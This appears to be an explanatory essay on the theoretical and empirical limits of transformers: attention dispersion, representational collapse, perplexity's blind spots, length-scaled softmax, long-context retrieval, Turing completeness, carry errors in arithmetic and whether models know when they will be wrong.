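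A simple average shows how quickly rounding can do this. The average of 999 ones and a single zero is 0.999. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds to 1, the same as the average of a thousand ones. This is only an illustration, since real attention weights are not uniform and real vectors have thousands of entries, but Barbero and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 7B. With repeated digits, the two final vectors were nearly as close as the number format allows at a length of only about 50 digits. Varied digits delayed the collapse, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

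Google's Gemini 1.5, a frontier model at the time, began to misidentify the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero at about 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first. The paper attributes this to the causal mask, which gives an early token many routes to the final position through the tokens in between, but a late token only a few. This is the same over-squashing seen in GNNs. When the researchers asked Gemini to count long runs of ones, its most common answer was 100, which suggests that it was estimating rather than counting.

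The proof assumes that the influence of position information fades with distance. The researchers concede that this isn't always true of rotary embeddings, the most common scheme, and rely on experiments for that case. Two strings that alternate 1 0 1 0 and 0 1 0 1 need not collapse, so a different way of encoding position might avoid the problem.

### Errors that perplexity misses

Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, can miss failures like these. It is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability, and its logarithm is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each correct token. Suppose a model copies a string of 1,000 bits and gives probability 1 to the first 999 correct bits but only 0.001 to the last. The copy is wrong, yet the log-perplexity is 6.9/1,000, or about 0.007, where zero is perfect.

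Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that such cases are unavoidable. Their proof uses a 2025 result by Pasten and colleagues, who extended the work on representational collapse and found collections of infinite sequences from which a transformer can model only one. If a standard transformer copies every prefix of some infinite bit string with certainty, then at every large enough length there is another string that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. The training signal from that second string also vanishes, so more training on it won't help. The researchers tested this on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed and the two perplexities converged, though Gemma's results were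 noisy.

Perplexity can also rank models wrongly on single answers, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a lower, and therefore better, log-perplexity of 0.50.

### Scaling the logits with length

The bound implies dispersion only while Δ stays fixed. If Δ grows as c log n, e^Δ equals n^c, and for any c above 1 the highest possible weight tends to 1 instead of 0. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the logits by log n, which amounts to lowering the temperature as the input gets longer. *Softmax is not Enough* cites earlier work that did this, and *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) traces the idea to Chiang and Cholak in 2022.

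Nakanishi's version, SSMax, multiplies the logits by s log n, where n is the number of items and each head learns its own s. If an item's logit exceeds the next highest by more than 1/s, that item's weight tends to 1 as n grows. With one logit of 3, 999 logits of −2, and s = 0.43, ordinary softmax gives the top item a weight of 0.13, and SSMax gives it 0.9996.

Nakanishi based the logarithm on an experiment in which a 162-million-parameter language model was free to learn a separate multiplier for every length, and the learned values closely followed a logarithm. Models trained with SSMax on 1,024 tokens could then find a seven-digit number hidden in text about ten times that long, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Part of this advantage may come from the test setup, because Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding to 50 times its training value without retraining,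 which hurt the standard model even on short texts. Removing s barely changed the model's loss (its log-perplexity) but made retrieval noticeably worse, a practical example of the trouble with perplexity.

The right amount of scaling is still unsettled. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that it depends on how many items have logits close to the highest one. The multiplier should grow between the square root of log n and the square of log n, depending on that number. Too little scaling leaves the top-scoring items mixed together, while too much makes attention collapse onto very few items. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how closely the keys cluster around the query.

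Other remedies keep the weights of irrelevant items from adding up. Sparse alternatives to softmax give zero weight to items whose logits fall below a threshold. Sparsemax, for example, subtracts the threshold from every logit and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. With one logit of 5 and the rest at 1, the threshold is 4 and the top item gets all the weight, whether there are ten items or ten million. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves this kind of stability for a family of such functions. A sliding window, which Google adopted in some layers of Gemma 2, lets each token attend only to those shortly before it, so n stops growing in those layers.

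Model builders have mostly kept softmax and adjusted it. *TabICLv2* (2026), an open model for tables of data, cites the dispersion result and uses temperature scaling because the alternatives don't work with widely used fast attention software. The Qwen language models use their own form of length scaling. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) includes SSMax in a broad comparison of design changes. But it trains on 1,024-token inputs and starts SSMax within 4% of the ordinary temperature at that length, so it is not a demanding test of whether SSMax helps on long inputs.

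### Searching a million tokens

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, provide a much harder one. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to name the document that answers a query when the whole collection is in its context. Training used 256 documents at a time. The tests went up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, and included many near-misses. On the MS MARCO collection, the models' first choice was right this often:

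| Method | 500 documents | 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch with ordinary softmax | 95.8% | 0.2% |
| With a sink | 96.5% | 2.5% |
| With SSMax | 95.5% | About 17% |
| With a shortlist of 256 documents | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini-3-flash, no special training | 95.0% | 16.2% |
| Conventional retriever | 95.5% | 20.2% |

In the layer where BlockSearch selects an answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The total output shrank by only about a third, so content from the wrong documents had replaced content from the right one. The sink, an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, can absorb spare weight but can't return any to the right document. Partway through, the model's own attention scores determine a shortlist of 256 documents, and later layers process only those.

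The last row of the table suggests that softmax doesn't explain the whole drop on MS MARCO. A conventional retriever scores each document separately, so other documents can't dilute the score, yet its result also fell, to 20.2%. Gemini's 16.2% isn't far below that. Most of the drop probably comes from the difficulty of telling the right document from so many near-misses.

The two causes are easier to separate on HotpotQA, another collection in the study. There the conventional retriever still found the right document among 10,000 79.5% of the time, while BlockSearch with ordinary softmax found it 0.5% of the time. SSMax raised that to 56.8%, and the shortlist raised it to 78.5%. Dispersion therefore seems to be severe when a model works far beyond its training length, but largely repairable with fairly simple changes. As the collection grew, individual heads also became worse at giving the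 right document the highest score. These changes can't fix that, because sharpening the weights doesn't help a head that scores a wrong document highest.

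## Whether neural networks reason

Sharper attention would make networks more accurate on long inputs, but Veličković does not define reasoning by accuracy. In Machine Learning Street Talk's 2025 episode, he says people can reason without always being right, and that he would make mistakes himself multiplying two 50-digit numbers. He wants a system to have some grasp of "the amount of effort that needs to go into" a computation. It should estimate how likely it is to go wrong, or decline problems too large for it. He says current systems learn in training to answer every time.

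Other people have something different in mind when they ask whether networks reason. Some want a network to execute a procedure correctly on inputs of any size. Others want it to compute for as long as a problem requires, as a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, a finite set of rules that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.)

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete networks are correct on graphs of any size, but people have to set the number of steps, so the networks have no measure of effort. A Turing machine has unlimited time, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Perfect awareness of effort is therefore impossible for programs in general, though it is easy for multiplication, where the number of digits determines the work.

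Veličković's standard is too easy to meet to serve as a definition of reasoning. A pocket calculator does not answer problems beyond its capacity when it shows an error message for a product too long for its display. The standard makes more sense as a condition for trusting a system that does reason.

### The fixed-budget argument

Veličković's reason for doubting that a network can execute algorithms reliably by itself goes roughly like this:

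1. The work a problem needs grows with its size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, and the best known method takes about n log n.
2. A network has a fixed computational budget.
3. On large enough inputs, the network will therefore fail.
4. Chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, gives it more steps, but this is a patch that helps with some problems and fails on others.

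The second premise seems to have come from his interviewer, since Veličković introduces it with the words "you've said".

A transformer does more work in each layer as the input grows. Attention over n tokens compares on the order of n² pairs, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the comparisons, just as it quadruples the steps of school multiplication. But the number of layers is fixed, so the number of steps the model can perform in sequence before producing the next token does not grow.

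In addition, the carry into each column can be computed directly from the digits, even though the usual method moves the carry one column at a time. A column receives a 1 exactly when some column to its right has digits that sum to 10 or more and every column in between sums to 9. This can be checked for all columns at once, so a 100-digit sum needs no more steps in sequence than a 10-digit one.

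Computer scientists study this kind of parallel computation with threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Threshold circuits of constant depth can add and multiply numbers of any length, although longer numbers need more gates. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that such circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. So without chain of thought, such a transformer can solve only problems that these circuits can solve.

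Most complexity theorists believe that this rules out some problems, such as deciding whether any route connects two nodes of a graph. Shortest-path algorithms such as Bellman–Ford also answer that question. The fixed-budget argument is therefore stronger for Bellman–Ford, which Veličković uses to criticise groups, than for multiplication, his example here.

Chain of thought removes this limit in principle. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a logarithmic number of intermediate steps adds little. With a polynomial number, and under some assumptions about the architecture, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The word "patch" understates this result. But they proved only that suitable weights exist, and a trained model also has to write enough steps and get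 them right.

### Are networks Turing machines?

A stronger version of the argument appeared on the show in April 2024. *Dr. Paul Lessard* (2024) has a segment titled "NNs are not Turing machines", which starts at 34:34 and lasts more than 18 minutes. According to the show's notes, Scarfe was the interviewer, and the limitation is that neural networks cannot do unbounded computation. Lessard, who co-wrote the categorical deep learning paper with Veličković, was optimistic that the limit comes from current architectures and training methods and is not fundamental.

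Duggar and Scarfe discussed the subject without guests in an episode recorded on 11 October 2024. MLST's notes for it list segments on finite automata and on the difficulty of training Turing-complete systems. The notes for another hosts-only conversation, about OpenAI's o1 models, list a segment on neural networks and Turing machines. MLST does not attribute the argument to Veličković in any of these notes, and Duggar does not appear in the 2025 episode.

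The formal answer depends on what we allow the network to do. *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), presents a theorem by Pérez and colleagues that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine if it writes intermediate steps. In the construction, each new token records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves in one step. Because earlier tokens are never erased, the transformer can find the symbol on the current square of the tape by using attention to retrieve the last step at which the machine visited that square.

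This theorem uses "average-hard" attention, which divides all the weight equally among the top-scoring tokens. Because of dispersion, ordinary softmax can't keep the weight on those tokens as the text grows. A real language model also has a limited context window and limited numerical precision, so it has finitely many possible states and, like a laptop, is not strictly a Turing machine. A laptop's sorting program keeps working after you add memory, but whether a trained network's procedure still works on longer inputs is an empirical question.

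The Lessard notes link to an early attempt to answer it, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. Transformers failed to generalise even on simple tasks such as parity, which asks whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. Networks with an added stack or tape did better on the harder tasks. These were small networks without chain of thought, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. Chiang and Cholak also constructed a transformer by hand in 2022 that computes parity at every length, so the results don't show that transformers are unable to compute it.

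### Arithmetic that training does not find

Full-sized language models show the same gap between possible and trained weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI coding agent write arithmetic directly into small models. The agent added attention heads and neurons to existing layers and calculated their weights, without training the model on examples. The agent could run the model on sums of up to 12 digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 25,600 examples from the same practice material.

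| Addition | 1–12 digits | 13–20 digits | 21–30 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 91.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Model with written weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For multiplication, the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 6 digits. The weights it wrote gave correct answers to every test problem at longer lengths, up to 20 digits, while fine-tuning reached at most 2.1% accuracy at those lengths. One of these additions to the model consists of 100 attention heads and 6,252 neurons in the first 12 of its 28 layers.

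So at 20 digits, a fixed number of layers does not prevent exact multiplication, and the obstacle is what the model learns in training. This evidence is limited because the fine-tuning run was small, the new components sometimes calculate with 64-bit numbers, which language models normally do not use, and success at 20 digits does not establish success with numbers of any length.

Asking the original model to reason step by step did not close the gap. In a pilot test, it solved 15% of 15-digit additions and none with 20 digits. It failed mostly because it did not reach an answer within 1,536 tokens. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model at three stages of post-training. Only the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, left it significantly more accurate with chain of thought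 than without, by 6.2 percentage points. All three versions did better when continuing from reasoning written by the last version, but that version often failed to finish 6-digit sums. The word "patch" seems fair for these small models.

### The addition test

The episode opens with Dudzik's claim that language models "cannot do addition. Not really." He says that ChatGPT can add a row of eights to a row of ones ending in a two because it recognises the pattern. If you change one of the eights to a seven, it either produces nonsense or still answers with a one followed by zeros.

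A four-digit version shows why the change matters. In 8888 + 1112, the last column sums to 10 and sends a carry to the left. The other three columns each sum to 9, so each passes the carry on, and the answer is 10000. In 8788 + 1112, the carry passes through the tens column and reaches the hundreds, where 7 + 1 + 1 makes only 9, so the carry stops there and the answer is 9900. A model that has memorised the look of the first problem will get the second one wrong.

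Dudzik gives no model version or error rate, but this is a good test, partly because random sums almost never include a long run of columns that each add up to 9. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so only about one random 30-digit sum in 4,000 has five such columns in a row. All ten of the agent-written addition modules scored 100% on random sums, but the agent reported that they can fail on a version of Dudzik's test with a run of 5 to 8 nines.

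A model that adds column by column should keep track of its carries. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations with a simple probe. Changing them should have changed the answer predictably, but the best method achieved this in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may represent the carries without using them to add column by column, although the method may also have missed where the model uses them.

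Cohen disagrees with Dudzik in the episode. He thinks a properly taught language model can learn the procedure for long addition, but will sometimes drop a digit or a carry, as people do.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both views in *AI-rithmetic*. They gave seven systems 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every system without a code tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most made some errors at 20 digits. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, so the error rates don't describe today's best models.

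Many of the mistakes were "close carries", where the model carried from a column that summed to 9 or failed to carry from one that summed to 10. These errors were often nearly independent of one another. If the model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting the right answer to a sum with n close carries is (1 − p)^n. With p = 2% and 15 close carries, that is 74%. As Cohen suggests, this is roughly how a person who knows the method but occasionally slips would do.

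The other common mistake, and the main one for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was to add the numbers with one of them shifted by a digit or more. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. Few people who had learned long addition would make mistakes in that pattern.

Dudzik thinks people who design GNNs have overlooked carrying. He describes a wheel with the digits 0 to 9 that must turn a second wheel whenever it passes from 9 to 0. A GNN usually sends a node's current state to its neighbours, but a 0 on the first wheel doesn't show whether there was a carry. Even knowing that the wheel went from 9 to 0 is not enough, because adding 1, adding 11 and subtracting 9 all produce that change but affect the second wheel differently.

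This is easy to build from discrete parts, but training by small adjustments requires something continuous. According to Dudzik, the simplest continuous example he and his colleagues know is the Hopf fibration, which divides a sphere in four-dimensional space into circles, one for each point of an ordinary sphere. The whole differs from a sphere and a circle simply paired together, just as a counter that runs from 0 to 99 differs from two unconnected ten-digit wheels. The counter returns to its start after 100 steps, while the two wheels, turning together, return after 10. Dudzik offers this as a direction for research and reports no network built on it.

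### Why not use a calculator?

A language model doesn't need to multiply unaided when it can call a program that multiplies without error. Veličković accepts that tools are useful, but says that even the best tool won't help a model that "cannot predict the right inputs" for it. The railway planners had this problem in 1955, when they could calculate a bottleneck exactly but had to guess the capacities used in the calculation. Dudzik adds that a model working through a long argument with many small sums would have to stop for a tool call at each one, which is slow.

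The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better than the others in Bie and colleagues' test, but it sometimes didn't use the tool, or copied the tool's answer incorrectly. These errors differ slightly from the one Veličković describes, but they also occur in the interaction between the model and the tool.

He also remarks that models perform hundreds of billions of multiplications to produce one token and still can't reliably multiply fairly small numbers. This proves little, because those multiplications are how the network runs, and it has no more access to them than a person has to the chemistry of their neurons.

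### Discovering an algorithm and executing one

Veličković argues that most of the scientific advances he knows of from language models came from pairing a model with an algorithm. He names three Google DeepMind systems. FunSearch evolves programs that a language model writes, AlphaCode generates many answers to a programming problem and groups them by behaviour, and AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a theorem prover. He says the algorithms have "very nice correctness guarantees". That is true of the theorem prover, but FunSearch's reliability comes from running and scoring every program, and AlphaCode's grouping does not guarantee a correct answer.

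He may have said this long before the episode came out in December 2025. The transcript has no recording date, and his most recent example, AlphaGeometry, is from January 2024. Another passage mentions MCP, a November 2024 standard for connecting models to tools, so the episode probably combines several recordings.

Two results from late 2026 look different. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives a faster method for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes in a graph. It lowers the exponent of the running time from 3 to 2.9995, refuting the standard assumption that the time must grow essentially as the cube of the number of nodes. Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.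 In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

The shortest-path result is in Veličković's own field, and a language model produced the original proof. His claim may have been fair when he made it, but it is now a poor guide to what models can discover. But the result doesn't show that a model can reliably execute a shortest-path algorithm without running code. The advance is also theoretical, because on a million nodes the new exponent alone would save less than 1% of the work.

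Errors matter less in discovery, where one correct attempt is enough, than in execution, where every step has to be right. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts, and a checker rejects all the bad ones. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 99.3%. Now suppose the model has to carry out 500 steps itself and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of getting them all right is 0.7%. Outside checking can therefore make an unreliable model very productive, whether the checker is a program that scores each candidate, as in FunSearch, or two experts who work through the proof afterwards. In this respect, the recent mathematics is consistent with the more modest part of Veličković's view, that the network has to be backed by something dependable.

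### Do models know when they will be wrong?

In long addition, a model could express the awareness Veličković asks for simply by giving its chance of success before answering. If it had its own error rate on close carries, it could calculate that chance by counting the close carries in the sum. A direct test would be to request this estimate for sums of increasing length and compare it with the model's actual accuracy.

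The evidence on self-assessment is mixed. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models could often predict whether they would answer a question correctly, but their predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that common benchmarks encourage bluffing because they award points for lucky guesses but none for "I don't know". Their argument supports Veličković's complaint about training and suggests that different scoring could fix part of the problem.

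In the arithmetic studies, some models clearly failed to back off. In Bie and colleagues' test, some produced answers thousands of digits long to sums of at most 100 digits. Dalton's final model sometimes kept writing even with a very large token budget, when it could have stopped and reported it was stuck.

Better incentives can't fix every case. Veličković's work on perplexity shows that a transformer can copy a long string wrongly while giving nearly every token a probability close to 1. When two long inputs produce identical final vectors, the model must assign them the same confidence, even if its answer is right for one and wrong for the other. It would need another signal, such as the length of the input, to determine when to decline.
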